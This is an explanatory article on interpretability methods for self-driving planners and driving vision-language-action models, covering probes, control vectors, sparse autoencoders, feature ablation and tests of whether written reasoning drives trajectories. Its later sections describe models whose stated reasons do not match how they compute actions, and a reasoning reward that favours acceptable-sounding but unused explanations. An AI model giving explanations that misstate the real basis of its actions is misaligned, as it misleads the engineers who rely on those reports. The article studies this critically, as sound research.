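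Percentages can hide some of what the reward layer receives. In the preprint's formula, $c_i$ is a list of logits, the raw scores that the network later converts to probabilities. With the usual conversion for a single concept, a logit of −5 becomes 0.7% and a logit of −9 becomes 0.01%. A driver would see "below 1%" in both cases, but a reward layer that takes the logits as input could produce different outputs. A near-zero percentage for "close to cyclist" therefore doesn't prove that this unit had no effect on the trajectory. The conclusion about the cyclist depends on the later analysis of the planner's inputs.

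### Testing for leakage

An engineer can look for leaked information in CW-Net's concept scores by trying to predict something the concepts aren't supposed to contain, such as the colour of the traffic light. She trains one small model to predict the colour from the correct concept labels and another to predict it from the scores. The first may do better than chance, because cars often stand still at red lights. If the second is more accurate than the first, the scores carry information about the light that the labels don't.

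This doesn't show that the reward layer uses the information. To find out, she can round every probability to 0 or 1 before it reaches the reward layer, which erases the difference between 81% and 84%, and let the planner drive in simulation. If it starts running red lights, it was relying on the decimals to detect them. Rounding also removes legitimate gradations, such as whether a car is fairly close or very close, so some loss of driving quality would be normal. The kind of failure is therefore more informative than the total score. The preprint's main results cover driving performance and concept accuracy, and neither can substitute for a test of this kind.

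If leakage turns up, the most direct repair is to add the missing concept. A planner that has a unit for red lights is less likely to encode them in another unit. Developers can also train the classifier on the labels first, freeze it, and then train the reward layer. The first repair needs labels for everything that matters to driving, and the second may make the planner drive worse if the named concepts don't contain enough information. A drop in performance after such a repair would show how much of the original driving depended on things nobody had named.

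Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that even an accurate CW-Net label can show that the current scene resembles training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but not why. Beside the traffic cone, the car stopped for a vehicle that wasn't there, and removing the cone made no difference. Whatever the planner mistook for a vehicle was represented somewhere in $z_i$, the unlabelled activations that the concept classifier takes as input. Kenny and colleagues suggest combining CW-Net with their earlier design, the prototype-wrapper network, which compared the current situation with specific recorded examples that an engineer could inspect for common elements.

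## Reading a driving model's internal activations

CW-Net adds a layer of named concepts to a planner, but the activations beneath that layer remain unlabelled, and most planners have no such layer. To find out what unlabelled activations represent, researchers record them over thousands of scenes and look for patterns that match something on the road. They then change the activations to see whether the planned path changes. The second step is necessary because a network can contain information about a red light that has no effect on its plan.

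### Linear probes and concept vectors

A linear probe is a very small model that predicts a property of the scene from a network's activations. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a planner's activations contain the colour of the traffic light. She runs the planner on a few thousand recorded scenes, saves the activations $h$ of one layer each time, and labels each scene "red" or "not red". She then fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ in

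$$p(\text{red}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

while the planner itself stays frozen. Take a layer with only two units. If their activations are 2 and 1, the weights 1.5 and −1, and the offset −0.5, the sum is 1.5 and the probe gives an 82% probability of red. If the probe does well on new scenes, the layer contains the colour in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

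Engineers keep probes simple because a large network might recover the colour from faint traces in the activations, and they would learn little about the planner from its success. The new scenes should come from different drives, because neighbouring frames of one recording are nearly identical. Motzkus and Bernhard, who probe a planner for speed, acceleration and route command, hold out entire drives for this reason.

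The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space that researchers call a concept vector. The further a scene's activations extend in that direction, the more strongly the network represents the concept.

A pedestrian detector usually outputs just a box labelled "person", but concept vectors can show what else it has learned. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) attaches small concept models for body parts to one layer of a trained detector. The layer's activations form a grid over the image. A concept model computes the same weighted sum at every grid position, which gives a mask with values from 0 to 1 for a body part such as an arm. This requires only a few extra labels and leaves the detector unchanged.

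*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) had already used body-part concepts to examine three standard networks. The networks represented body parts in mostly the same way regardless of how large the person appeared in the image. This matters because a distant pedestrian covers only a few pixels. If the networks represented small arms differently, tests of the concept on nearby pedestrians would be poor evidence about distant ones. But the result doesn't show that the networks detect distant pedestrians reliably.

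### Why a readable concept may have no effect

A detector can contain evidence of an arm and still report no person. Schwalbe and colleagues use this mismatch to find errors. They write the rule "heads and limbs belong to a person" as a formula for each position $p$ in the image:

$$F(p) = \text{IsBodyPart}(p) \rightarrow \text{IsPartOfAPerson}(p)$$

In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true. One version gives "if $a$, then $b$" the truth value $\min(1, 1-a+b)$. If the concept model reports an arm with a value of 0.9, and the detector's value for a person at or near that spot is only 0.2, the rule's truth value is 0.3. A monitor that displays the value of the rule's negation, 0.7, can raise an alarm. Schwalbe and colleagues report that a single rule of this kind uncovered a substantial proportion of detection errors. Unless the concept model was wrong, the detector contained the right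 information in each of these cases but did not produce the right output.

An engineer could also misread a probe of the faulty planner at the junction, which stops only for stationary cars. Nearly every red light in its training recordings came with a stationary car, so a probe for red lights could rely on activations that represent the car. The engineer can check for this by testing the probe on red lights with no car in front. Even if the probe still detects the red lights, the planner's later layers may not use the colour. To find out, she has to change the activations and see whether the planned path changes.

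### Control vectors in motion prediction

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) changed activations this way in three models that forecast where road users will go. They first trained probes to classify each road user's speed, acceleration, direction and type. For one model, RedMotion, the probe classified speed correctly 94.5% of the time on Waymo's recordings. This is unsurprising, since the models receive past speed and acceleration as inputs.

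They then built control vectors. For speed, they collected activations from fast and slow road users, subtracted one set from the other and used principal component analysis to reduce the differences to a single direction $v$. While the model runs, they add this direction to its activations:

$$h' = h + \tau v$$

The setting $\tau$ controls the strength. Forecast speeds rose and fell almost in proportion to $\tau$, and the forecasts remained feasible. When Taş and Wagner made a car faster just before a predicted right turn, the model also changed the car's route to fit the lanes.

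This is good evidence that the direction affects the forecast, but it may not represent speed alone. The speed vector is only 11.5 degrees from the acceleration vector and 10.9 degrees from the vector that leads from "pedestrian" to "vehicle". Two unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. So using the speed vector to increase a pedestrian's speed in the model also makes the pedestrian's representation in the later layers more like a vehicle's. Taş and Wagner expected this similarity because vehicles move faster than pedestrians, but it means the label "speed" is too narrow.

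The control vector worked much less well when the probe was less accurate. For a RedMotion model trained on another dataset, Argoverse 2, the probe's accuracy was 75%, and the fit between $\tau$ and the change in speed, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.97 to 0.28. This comparison covers only two models, but it suggests checking a probe's accuracy before trying to steer the model with the same concept.

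Taş and Wagner also tested whether a control vector could adapt a model to slower traffic. When they halved the future speeds in Waymo's recordings, the best of the model's six forecasts was off by 3.27 metres on average. With $\tau$ set to reduce speeds by 50%, the error fell to 1.17 metres. However, the researchers knew how much slower the traffic was, which a car in an unfamiliar city would have to estimate. Halving the speed of every forecast might also have worked equally well.

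### Why single units mix meanings

Probes and control vectors can only find concepts that someone thought to label. An engineer who wants to discover unexpected ones might inspect the network's units one at a time, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction that spans several units. Two units are enough for three concepts:

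| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 1 | 0 |
| Car ahead | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cyclist | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If unit 1 has an activation of −0.5, there may be a car or a cyclist, and only unit 2's activation distinguishes them. This arrangement works only if most concepts are absent from most road scenes, as ambulances and horses are, because the activations of concepts that occur together can cancel out. For example, a car and a cyclist together give −1 on unit 1 and 0 on unit 2, which exactly cancels a red light.

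### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder uses this rarity to separate the concepts again. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed a version for language models whose top-k rule driving researchers have since adopted. It takes an activation $x$, computes a short list of active features $z$ and rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

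The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a value for each feature, and the top-k rule keeps the $k$ highest values and sets the others to zero. If the values are 3.1, 0.2, 2.4 and 0.9, and $k$ is 2, the rule keeps only 3.1 and 2.4. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one direction for each feature. It multiplies each kept value by its feature's direction and adds the results. Training reduces the reconstruction loss $L$, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. In the two-unit example, a good autoencoder would learn three features, one for each row of the table.

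Researchers usually name each feature by looking at the scenes in which it is most active, and they can easily choose a name that is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a language-model feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" scored well on an automatic test, although the feature was much more specific. Similarly, a feature that responds only to white vans close ahead could be labelled "car ahead".

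A low reconstruction loss doesn't prove that the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features and $k = 1$ could store every activation as its own feature, which would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining any of them.

Even a small reconstruction error can make a model fail. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues trained autoencoders on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm, in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026). At one middle layer, the autoencoder captured 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but replacing the activations with the reconstruction cut the robot's success rate from 68% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each component of a movement from 256 discrete values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and most failed runs ended with the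 arm barely moving. Another robot model, π0.5, outputs continuous movements, and its success rate stayed above 95% in the same test.

To edit a feature without this damage, Jin and colleagues keep the original activation and add only the difference that the edit makes:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

Here $z'$ is the edited list of features. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays in the model.

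Taş and Wagner used sparse autoencoders to refine their control vectors. The fit between $\tau$ and the change in speed improved slightly, from 0.969 to 0.984, which they take as a sign of more distinct features. However, the refined speed vector was closer than before to the acceleration vector (9.5 degrees) and to the pedestrian-to-vehicle vector (7.8 degrees), which suggests that the features were not more distinct.

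### Linking features to outputs

A feature can be active in a scene without affecting the model's decision. Motzkus and Bernhard use relevance propagation, attribution patching and activation patching to find the features that do affect it.

Relevance propagation starts from the output and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer. A unit with activation $z_i$ and weight $w_i$ contributes $c_i = w_i z_i$ to the layer above, and receives a matching share of that layer's relevance $R$:

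$$R_i = R \cdot \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$ If "car ahead" contributes 4 and "straight road" contributes 1 to a proposal's score of 10, they receive 8 and 2. Researchers can also follow one feature's relevance back to the camera image, which gives a heat map for that feature alone. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that such maps mislead when a feature represents lighting or the layout of the whole scene.

Activation patching is a direct experiment. The researcher replaces one feature's value with its average over many scenes, $\bar{z}_i$, reruns the rest of the model and records the change in the output $f$:

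$$I_i = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(z) - f(z^{(i \leftarrow \bar{z}_i)})\big|$$

This requires a separate run for every feature. Attribution patching instead estimates the change for all features at once, by multiplying each feature's gradient by its distance from the average:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar{z}_i)$$

Because attribution patching relies on gradients, it can miss the influence of a feature whose effect has saturated. Suppose the $r$ in the earlier planner, which brakes at $3\min(1, 2r)$ m/s², is now the value of a "red light" feature that is 1 in this scene and 0.2 on average. The gradient at 1 is zero, so attribution patching estimates that the feature has no influence. Activation patching replaces the 1 with 0.2, which reduces the braking from 3 to 1.2 m/s², so it measures an influence of 1.8 m/s².

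Motzkus and Bernhard use attribution patching to select candidates and run activation patching only on those, so they could miss a saturated feature like this one. They then keep the links whose effect exceeds a set fraction of the strongest effect on the same output. These links form a circuit, a sparse map of which features influence which outputs. Because the threshold is relative, every output keeps at least one link, even if all the effects on it are tiny.

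### "Car ahead" features and the traffic-light score

In July 2026, Motzkus and Bernhard applied these methods to two end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPad. Both planners score many proposed trajectories and follow the best one. GTRS has a separate output for each part of the driving score, such as collisions, progress and traffic lights. The researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder just before the scoring step. For GTRS, they chose one with 256 features, 64 of them active at a time.

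Several features responded to a vehicle in front but differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour. Another responded to yellow road markings at left turns. In a scene where the car could have turned left, this feature was highly active but counted against the planner's chosen proposal to go straight on. A list of active features alone would have wrongly suggested that the markings supported the decision.

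The circuit linked the "car ahead" features to every part of the score, including traffic-light compliance. Motzkus and Bernhard interpret the traffic-light link as a learned correlation, because a car close in front often means there is a junction or a signal, which would make it an example of the junction shortcut in a real planner.

The evidence that the link exists is fairly good because it comes from changing the features, but there is little evidence that the link does harm. Motzkus and Bernhard computed the circuit from the ten scenes in which each feature was most active, and the exact test measures the size of an effect but not its direction. The planner's traffic-light compliance was already 0.9987 out of 1, so few errors could be due to the shortcut. A leading car also provides some evidence about the light, because its driver has presumably seen it. For a more decisive, paired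 test, the engineer could remove the car from scenes with a red light and see whether the predicted traffic-light score rises for a proposal that crosses the line.

When Motzkus and Bernhard repeated the analysis for proposals likely to hit the leading vehicle, the "car ahead" features had a much stronger influence on GTRS's collision scores. This result is more reassuring, because a sound planner should behave this way.

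### The rear camera that iPad does not use

The study's clearest finding is that iPad's planner had apparently learned to drive without the rear camera. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed that camera's image, none of the feature activations changed. They also found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to the camera.

This is strong evidence because the test is simple and showed no effect at all. A car that changes lanes needs to know about faster traffic behind it, so a developer could respond by adding training scenes in which that traffic matters. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM data also ignore the rear camera, but each model still needs to be tested.

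### Removing three features from GTRS

Motzkus and Bernhard also tried to improve GTRS by removing features. Their circuit analysis suggested that feature 177 lowered several parts of the score, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene, without retraining the planner. The original planner had an EPDMS of 0.524. The table shows how the planner scored after they inserted the autoencoder and then removed the features.

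| Measure | Autoencoder inserted | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Stays on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Drives in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoids at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeps a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeys traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The planner became more cautious. It left the drivable area about half as often, and its progress score fell by about a sixth. EPDMS rewards this trade because it penalises leaving the road much more heavily than slow progress. A developer might get a similar result by giving progress less weight when combining GTRS's separate outputs. Without a comparison of the two methods, it isn't clear that removing features is the better fix.

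The gain may also be smaller on new scenes. Motzkus and Bernhard report the scores on NAVSIM's evaluation data and do not describe separate data for choosing the features. If they chose the features using the same scenes, some of the improvement may be specific to those scenes.

The other autoencoders trained in the study give further reason for caution. With no features removed, the five top-k versions produced scores from 0.418 to 0.552, although each captured more than 96% of the variance in the activations. Just inserting the best one raised the score above the original planner's. Small, unplanned disturbances before the scoring step can therefore change EPDMS by more than the 0.096 gained from the removal. The final score of 0.593 is still higher than any of these, so the removal may well have helped.

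The natural control would be to remove three other features that are active about as often. Jin and colleagues ran a similar control on their robot models. In OpenVLA, they switched off single features whose activation changed at key moments of a task, and the success rate fell by 19 points on average. Switching off randomly chosen features made almost no difference, so the choice of feature mattered. In the part of π0.5 that generates movements, switching off the selected features lowered success by 81 to 96 points, but switching off random features at one layer also lowered it by 23 points, so a large effect there was less specific to the selected features.

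Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three GTRS features for their effect on the scores rather than for what they represent. So even if the gain is real, an engineer would still need to find out what the planner had been getting wrong.

The paper's stated aim is better closed-loop behaviour, but it tests the planner on NAVSIM, which its introduction describes as an open-loop benchmark. The test therefore can't show whether the more cautious planner would get stuck or force drivers behind it to brake.

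### Recovering the route command

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (October 2026) examines a planner that the researchers built for the study. The planner takes one front-camera image, four seconds of past motion and a route command (left, right or straight on). All of this passes through a single vector of 384 numbers before the planner generates and scores 50 proposals, so the researchers knew which activations to examine.

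They trained a sparse autoencoder with 384 features on that vector, with 24 active at a time. The autoencoder has no more features than the vector has units, so it can't recover more concepts than units, even if the vector stores more in superposition. The researchers then grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes and found four main groups. The most active group matched the route command in 98.3% of scenes.

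The figure is less impressive than it seems, because the planner builds the initial version of its 384-number vector from the route command and the past motion. The autoencoder therefore recovered information that the researchers had supplied. Most scenes were also easy, since the accuracies for straight driving (99.8%), left turns (92.9%) and right turns (86.4%) imply that between 78% and 89% of them were straight. A method that always answered "straight" would be right at least 78% of the time.

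The result is still a useful check, because an autoencoder that lost the route command couldn't be relied on to preserve subtler information. A second grouping method put 94% of the features in the same groups, so the structure doesn't depend much on the choice of method. However, the four groups alone don't show that the features represent what is in the camera images.

### How much comes from the image

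To measure the camera's contribution, the researchers ran the planner on 9,000 images. They combined each image with every route command and with two motion histories, one stationary and one at a steady 6 m/s. They then calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route command | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Route command and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
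| Image | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

A combination effect occurs when the influence of one input depends on another. For example, a red light might change the features a lot when the car is moving and very little when it is already stopped.

So the image contributes to about a third of the variation, and the other two-thirds come from the route command and past motion alone. This is solid evidence that the features contain visual information. The exact shares are less reliable because they depend on the researchers' choice of two very different motion histories and cover all variation in the features, including any that never affects the path.

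The researchers also edited the camera images while holding the other inputs fixed. They changed 193 green lights to red and 95 red lights to green, and added 145 pedestrians and 46 stop signs. In one example, turning the light red strongly changed a few features and switched the plan from driving on to stopping. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. These examples show that the planner can respond to changes in the camera image, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* also shows failed edits, including one in which the image editor put a stop sign in an odd place and deleted the parked cars.

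### Steering the features

If a feature rises when a light turns red, and the planner uses it to decide when to stop, raising the feature by hand should increase braking. The researchers tested this with the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

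This is weak evidence that each feature separately causes braking. The paper calls the effects "moderate in magnitude", which seems to overstate them. A red light may affect the planner through several features together, so that raising only one of them has little effect or the wrong effect.

Some individual features worked much better. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes tested, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers selected it as the best of 340 active features using those same scenes, so the effect might be smaller elsewhere. Feature 137 belongs to the group that was most active in fast driving on a straight route, so an engineer who had looked only at when it was active would probably not have named it "braking".

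A comparison across many features also shows that their names can be misleading. The researchers checked whether each feature's correlation with the planner's behaviour in ordinary scenes predicted how that behaviour would change when they increased the feature's activation. The correlation predicted the direction of the change 60% of the time for sideways movement, but only 40% of the time for the curvature of the path, which is worse than guessing.

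### Using the features to choose better paths

The October study also tested whether sparse features could improve the planner. The researchers trained a small extra network, called an adapter, to correct the scores of the 50 proposals. With the sparse features as input, the adapter reduced the average displacement error of the chosen path by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres from the planner's original 1.40 metres.

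Most of this gain didn't require a sparse autoencoder. With raw activations, the adapter reduced the error by 2.74%, which is 80% of the reduction it achieved with sparse features. Another version, whose encoder was the same size but started from random values and was trained directly for the task, reduced it by 2.86%. The sparse features therefore reduced the error by 0.7 percentage points more than the raw activations did, or about 1 centimetre.

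The researchers reported results on the same validation split they had used to decide when to stop training the adapter. They gave no error margins, so a difference of 1 centimetre could be due to chance. The larger gain shared by all three versions is more credible, but it shows only that the activations contained useful information the original scorer did not use.

### Robot arms and vision-language-action models

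Published work on the features of vision-language-action models has concentrated on robot arms. Motzkus and Bernhard observe that detailed analysis of the underlying concepts is still largely missing for driving models of this type. The robot studies give some idea of what to expect, because robot models also turn camera images and language into movement.

Jin and colleagues describe several ways to read a model's internal activations. Häon and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the activations that correspond to the speed and height of a robot's hand. Swann and colleagues (2026) sorted sparse features into general ones and ones that reflect memorised examples. Their method starts with the activations, and people then label the features by watching videos of the robot.

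Jin and colleagues start with the robot's movements instead. They reduce the path of its hand to a few key moments, such as grasping or releasing an object, and group similar moments within each task. They then rank features by how sharply their activation changes at those moments. A driving version could use the start of braking or a lane change as key moments. But the method misses events that don't alter the movement. If a planner drove past a cyclist without reacting, the method would find no key moment, although an engineer would want to examine that case.

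Some edits changed how the robot did its task without making it fail. In two bowl-lifting tasks, raising one feature in each by half made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 and 7.2 centimetres higher, and every attempt succeeded. One of the two features came from the randomly chosen comparison group, so finding it did not require the ranking. Features selected for one task mattered about as much for others, which suggests that many of them help control movement in general and have no narrow meaning.

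The strength of an edit is hard to set. As Jin and colleagues suppressed features in π0.5 more strongly, the success rate fell from normal to near zero over a narrow range of strengths. On a real robot, they limited the strength of every edit because a badly chosen edit could cause large movements and endanger people nearby. Anyone trying the same edits on a car would have to start in a simulator.

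## Explanations and reasoning in words

Interpreting a planner's activations is slow and requires autoencoders and steering tests. Some driving models also produce sentences such as "slowing for the cyclist ahead", which are quicker to interpret and which anyone can read. The value of such a sentence as an explanation depends on whether the model produces it before, alongside or after the trajectory.

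### Where the text sits in the computation

A captioner describes a decision that a planner has already made, so its text can't have influenced the trajectory. The captioner's input determines what the text is evidence of. If the captioner receives only the camera image and the finished trajectory, it has no more information than a passenger and can only give a reason that usually goes with such a scene. If it receives the planner's activations instead, it works like a linear probe with a large vocabulary. A caption that mentions a red light is then some evidence that the activations contain the colour, though the planner may not use it. Developers who use this method should check that the captioner doesn't also receive the camera image, since it could detect the red light from there.

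A question-answering model responds to questions about the scene, such as "What colour is the traffic light?" The same network may produce the answers and the trajectory as separate outputs. In OmniDrive, for example, the trajectory planner doesn't take the written reasoning as input, according to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, by Manalu, Wazir and colleagues. A correct answer from such a model suggests that the network can recognise the light, but the trajectory might still not depend on it.

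A reasoning model generates text first, then computes the trajectory using that text as one input. This is the only one of the three designs in which the text could help determine the trajectory. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models work this way. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) traces the order of steps in the released code, where a language decoder produces the reasoning before a separate decoder generates the trajectory.

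However, *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the trajectory decoder draws on everything the language model has stored for the scene, including its activations for the camera images, the past motion, the prompt and the reasoning text. The decoder could therefore plan a sensible path from the images and ignore the text.

### Captions, questions and missing images

Researchers began with datasets of descriptions. BDD-X, from 2018, contains a small set of human-written explanations of drivers' behaviour. Two question-and-answer datasets followed in 2024. LingoQA, from the LINGO work at the British self-driving company Wayve, has free-form questions, while DriveLM links questions about perception, prediction and planning in a graph. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that LingoQA and DriveLM both grade the language against reference answers and don't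 measure how it relates to the driving.

A model can also give the right answer without using the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark built to detect this. It has 20,498 question-and-answer pairs on 19,200 camera frames and covers perception, prediction, planning and explanation. Models answer under 17 settings, including clean images, corrupted images and text alone. If a model's answer stays the same when the image is removed, the answer didn't depend on the image.

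*Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) summarises the benchmark as showing that models often produce plausible answers without proper visual grounding. The questions are part of the problem. In one multiple-choice set about the car's behaviour, drawn from DriveLM, about 78.6% of the correct answers are "going straight", so a model can get that score by always choosing it. If a model scored 84% with images and 79% without them, only the 5-point difference would be evidence that it had used the images.

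### How NVIDIA labelled causes for Alpamayo-R1

In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA criticises earlier collections of driving explanations for vague advice such as "be cautious" and for superficial reasons such as sunny weather. Some also cited events that had not happened yet, because the annotators had watched the whole video. NVIDIA designed its own dataset, Chain of Causation, to avoid these faults. It has 700,000 video segments, which the company labelled in four steps:

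1. Software selects clips in which the driver makes a clear decision, such as stopping for a lead vehicle or changing lanes.
2. It marks the moment of decision, typically half a second before the car starts to respond.
3. The annotator watches only the two seconds before that moment and lists the things that could have influenced the driver.
4. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a fixed list, and writes a sentence linking them to the causes already listed.

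Language models such as GPT-5 labeled most of the data by a similar procedure, and roughly a tenth of the data has human-verified labels. To check the machine labels, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, and its answers matched those of human reviewers 92% of the time. By this measure, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones.

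Under one of the quality rules, annotators should prefer the immediate cause of an action. The car at the junction has a red light and a stationary car ahead, so annotators would record that it stops for the car in front and treat the red light as background. That is a reasonable description of driving, but a model trained on such labels would write "stop for the lead vehicle" in this scene whether its planner responds to red lights or only to stationary cars.

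The labels are also an annotator's or GPT-5's inferences, from a recording, about why a human driver had probably slowed down. Training on them teaches the model which reasons people find appropriate for a scene, but the labels don't depend on how the model itself computes a trajectory.

### Rewarding agreement between reasoning and action

The model first learns to reproduce the labelled text and the recorded trajectories. NVIDIA found that the model's text and trajectory could still contradict each other after this training, so it added a stage of reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model produces several pairs of text and trajectory for the same scene, and training makes the pairs with above-average rewards more likely.

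The reward has three parts. The first is reasoning quality, which a large reasoning model grades from 0 to 5 by comparing the text with the label. The second is agreement between the text and the trajectory. Software converts the trajectory into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the text, and gives a score of 1 if speed and steering both match and 0 otherwise. The third part penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the recorded path.

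NVIDIA tested these rewards on a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters. The last row adds the safety reward.

| Training | Average path error | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and agreement rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
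| With all rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, rewarding good reasoning on its own produced much better text, but the text matched the trajectory less often than before. A developer who judged the model by its explanations would have seen a large improvement, even though the explanations had become a worse guide to what the car would do.

The agreement reward fixed this, raising the score by 37%, the figure NVIDIA advertises. Some improvement was to be expected, because the score measures what the reward trained. The text and trajectory still disagreed about 15% of the time.

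The figures don't describe the publicly released version of Alpamayo-R1. According to Manalu and colleagues, NVIDIA trained that version by imitation only and used reinforcement learning on its successor, Alpamayo 1.5.

### What reasoning added to the driving

To test whether the text helps the model drive, NVIDIA trained otherwise similar models to output a trajectory alone, a trajectory with a short list of actions, or a trajectory with full causal reasoning. On difficult scenes, the best of six sampled trajectories was off by 0.994, 0.928 and 0.868 metres respectively. The reasoning model's error was about 12% lower than the trajectory-only model's, but about half of that gain came from naming the actions without giving reasons. The rest may come from the reasons or from the extra computation that a longer text allows.

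In closed-loop simulations of 75 demanding scenarios, the reasoning model left the road in 11% of runs and the trajectory-only model in 17%. NVIDIA also reports a 25% reduction in close encounters, but this was a drop from 4% to 3%, with error margins of 2 to 3 points. The distance driven per at-fault event hardly changed (0.87 km against 0.86). The evidence that reasoning kept the car on the road is therefore stronger than the evidence that it kept the car away from other road users.

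Generating the text also takes time. On NVIDIA's test hardware, the reasoning model needed 99 milliseconds per decision, including 70 to write about 40 tokens (words or parts of words). The trajectory-only model needed 29 milliseconds. NVIDIA reports that a test vehicle with Alpamayo-R1 drove through city streets without human intervention, but this doesn't show whether the model's written reasons were the real reasons for its decisions.

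### Why agreement is not faithfulness

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write a reasoning model as a product of two probabilities. With $o$ for the observed scene, $z$ for the text and $a$ for the trajectory,

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid z, o)\,\pi(z \mid o)$$

The scene $o$ appears in both factors, so it can produce the text and the trajectory separately. The two will agree as long as both depend on the same features of the scene.

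At the junction, the stationary car in the image could make the faulty planner's trajectory decoder brake and its language model write the false message "stopping for the red light". The two outputs would agree, although neither depended on the light.

NVIDIA's agreement reward can't detect this fault because it compares only the behaviour. "Stopping for the red light" and "stopping for the stationary car" both score 1 if the vehicle stops. The reasoning reward could make the problem worse. If a model predicted braking from the vehicle's falling speed, a sentence that reported this would differ from the label and get a low grade. Training would therefore favour a more acceptable-sounding reason, even though the model hadn't used it.

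Foutter and colleagues prove that agreement between the text and the trajectory is necessary for faithfulness, under a strict definition in which the scene can influence the trajectory only through the text. But agreement is not sufficient, because a model can write text that fully matches its trajectory without using that text to compute it. Their definition is probably too strict for a real planner. "Stop behind the waiting car" doesn't include the 13-metre distance to the car, so the decoder needs the image to brake at the right rate. For most purposes, it would be enough if the text determined the choice to stop and the image supplied the distances.

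### Replacing the reasoning

The most direct test is to replace the text, keep the scene the same, and see whether the trajectory follows the new text. Any rewording can disturb a network slightly, so Manalu and colleagues subtract the effect of a harmless paraphrase. If $D$ is the average distance between two trajectories, the effect of an edit $T$ is

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{own}})$$

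where $a_{\text{own}}$ is the trajectory the model produces from its own unedited text. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6.

The four models tested were AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. AutoVLA writes its text and its trajectory as one sequence of tokens, while ORION compresses its reasoning into a single planning token. The table gives the effects in metres. In the "changed decision" edit, a language model rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". The last column shows how far the trajectory moved when the cameras went blank. ORION's results come from 799 DriveLM scenes, and the other models' results come from 349 recorded driving events.

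| Model | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision from another scene | Changed decision | Cameras blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Removing their text affected ORION and AutoVLA more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, changing the decision in the text had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently to changes in content.

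Alpamayo 1.5 also produced almost the same path without any text, after accounting for the effect of paraphrasing. The wrong text can push its trajectory off course, but its own text seems to add little to what the decoder already gets from the images. Editing a sentence can therefore change the model's decision even if the original sentence was not the reason for the original decision.

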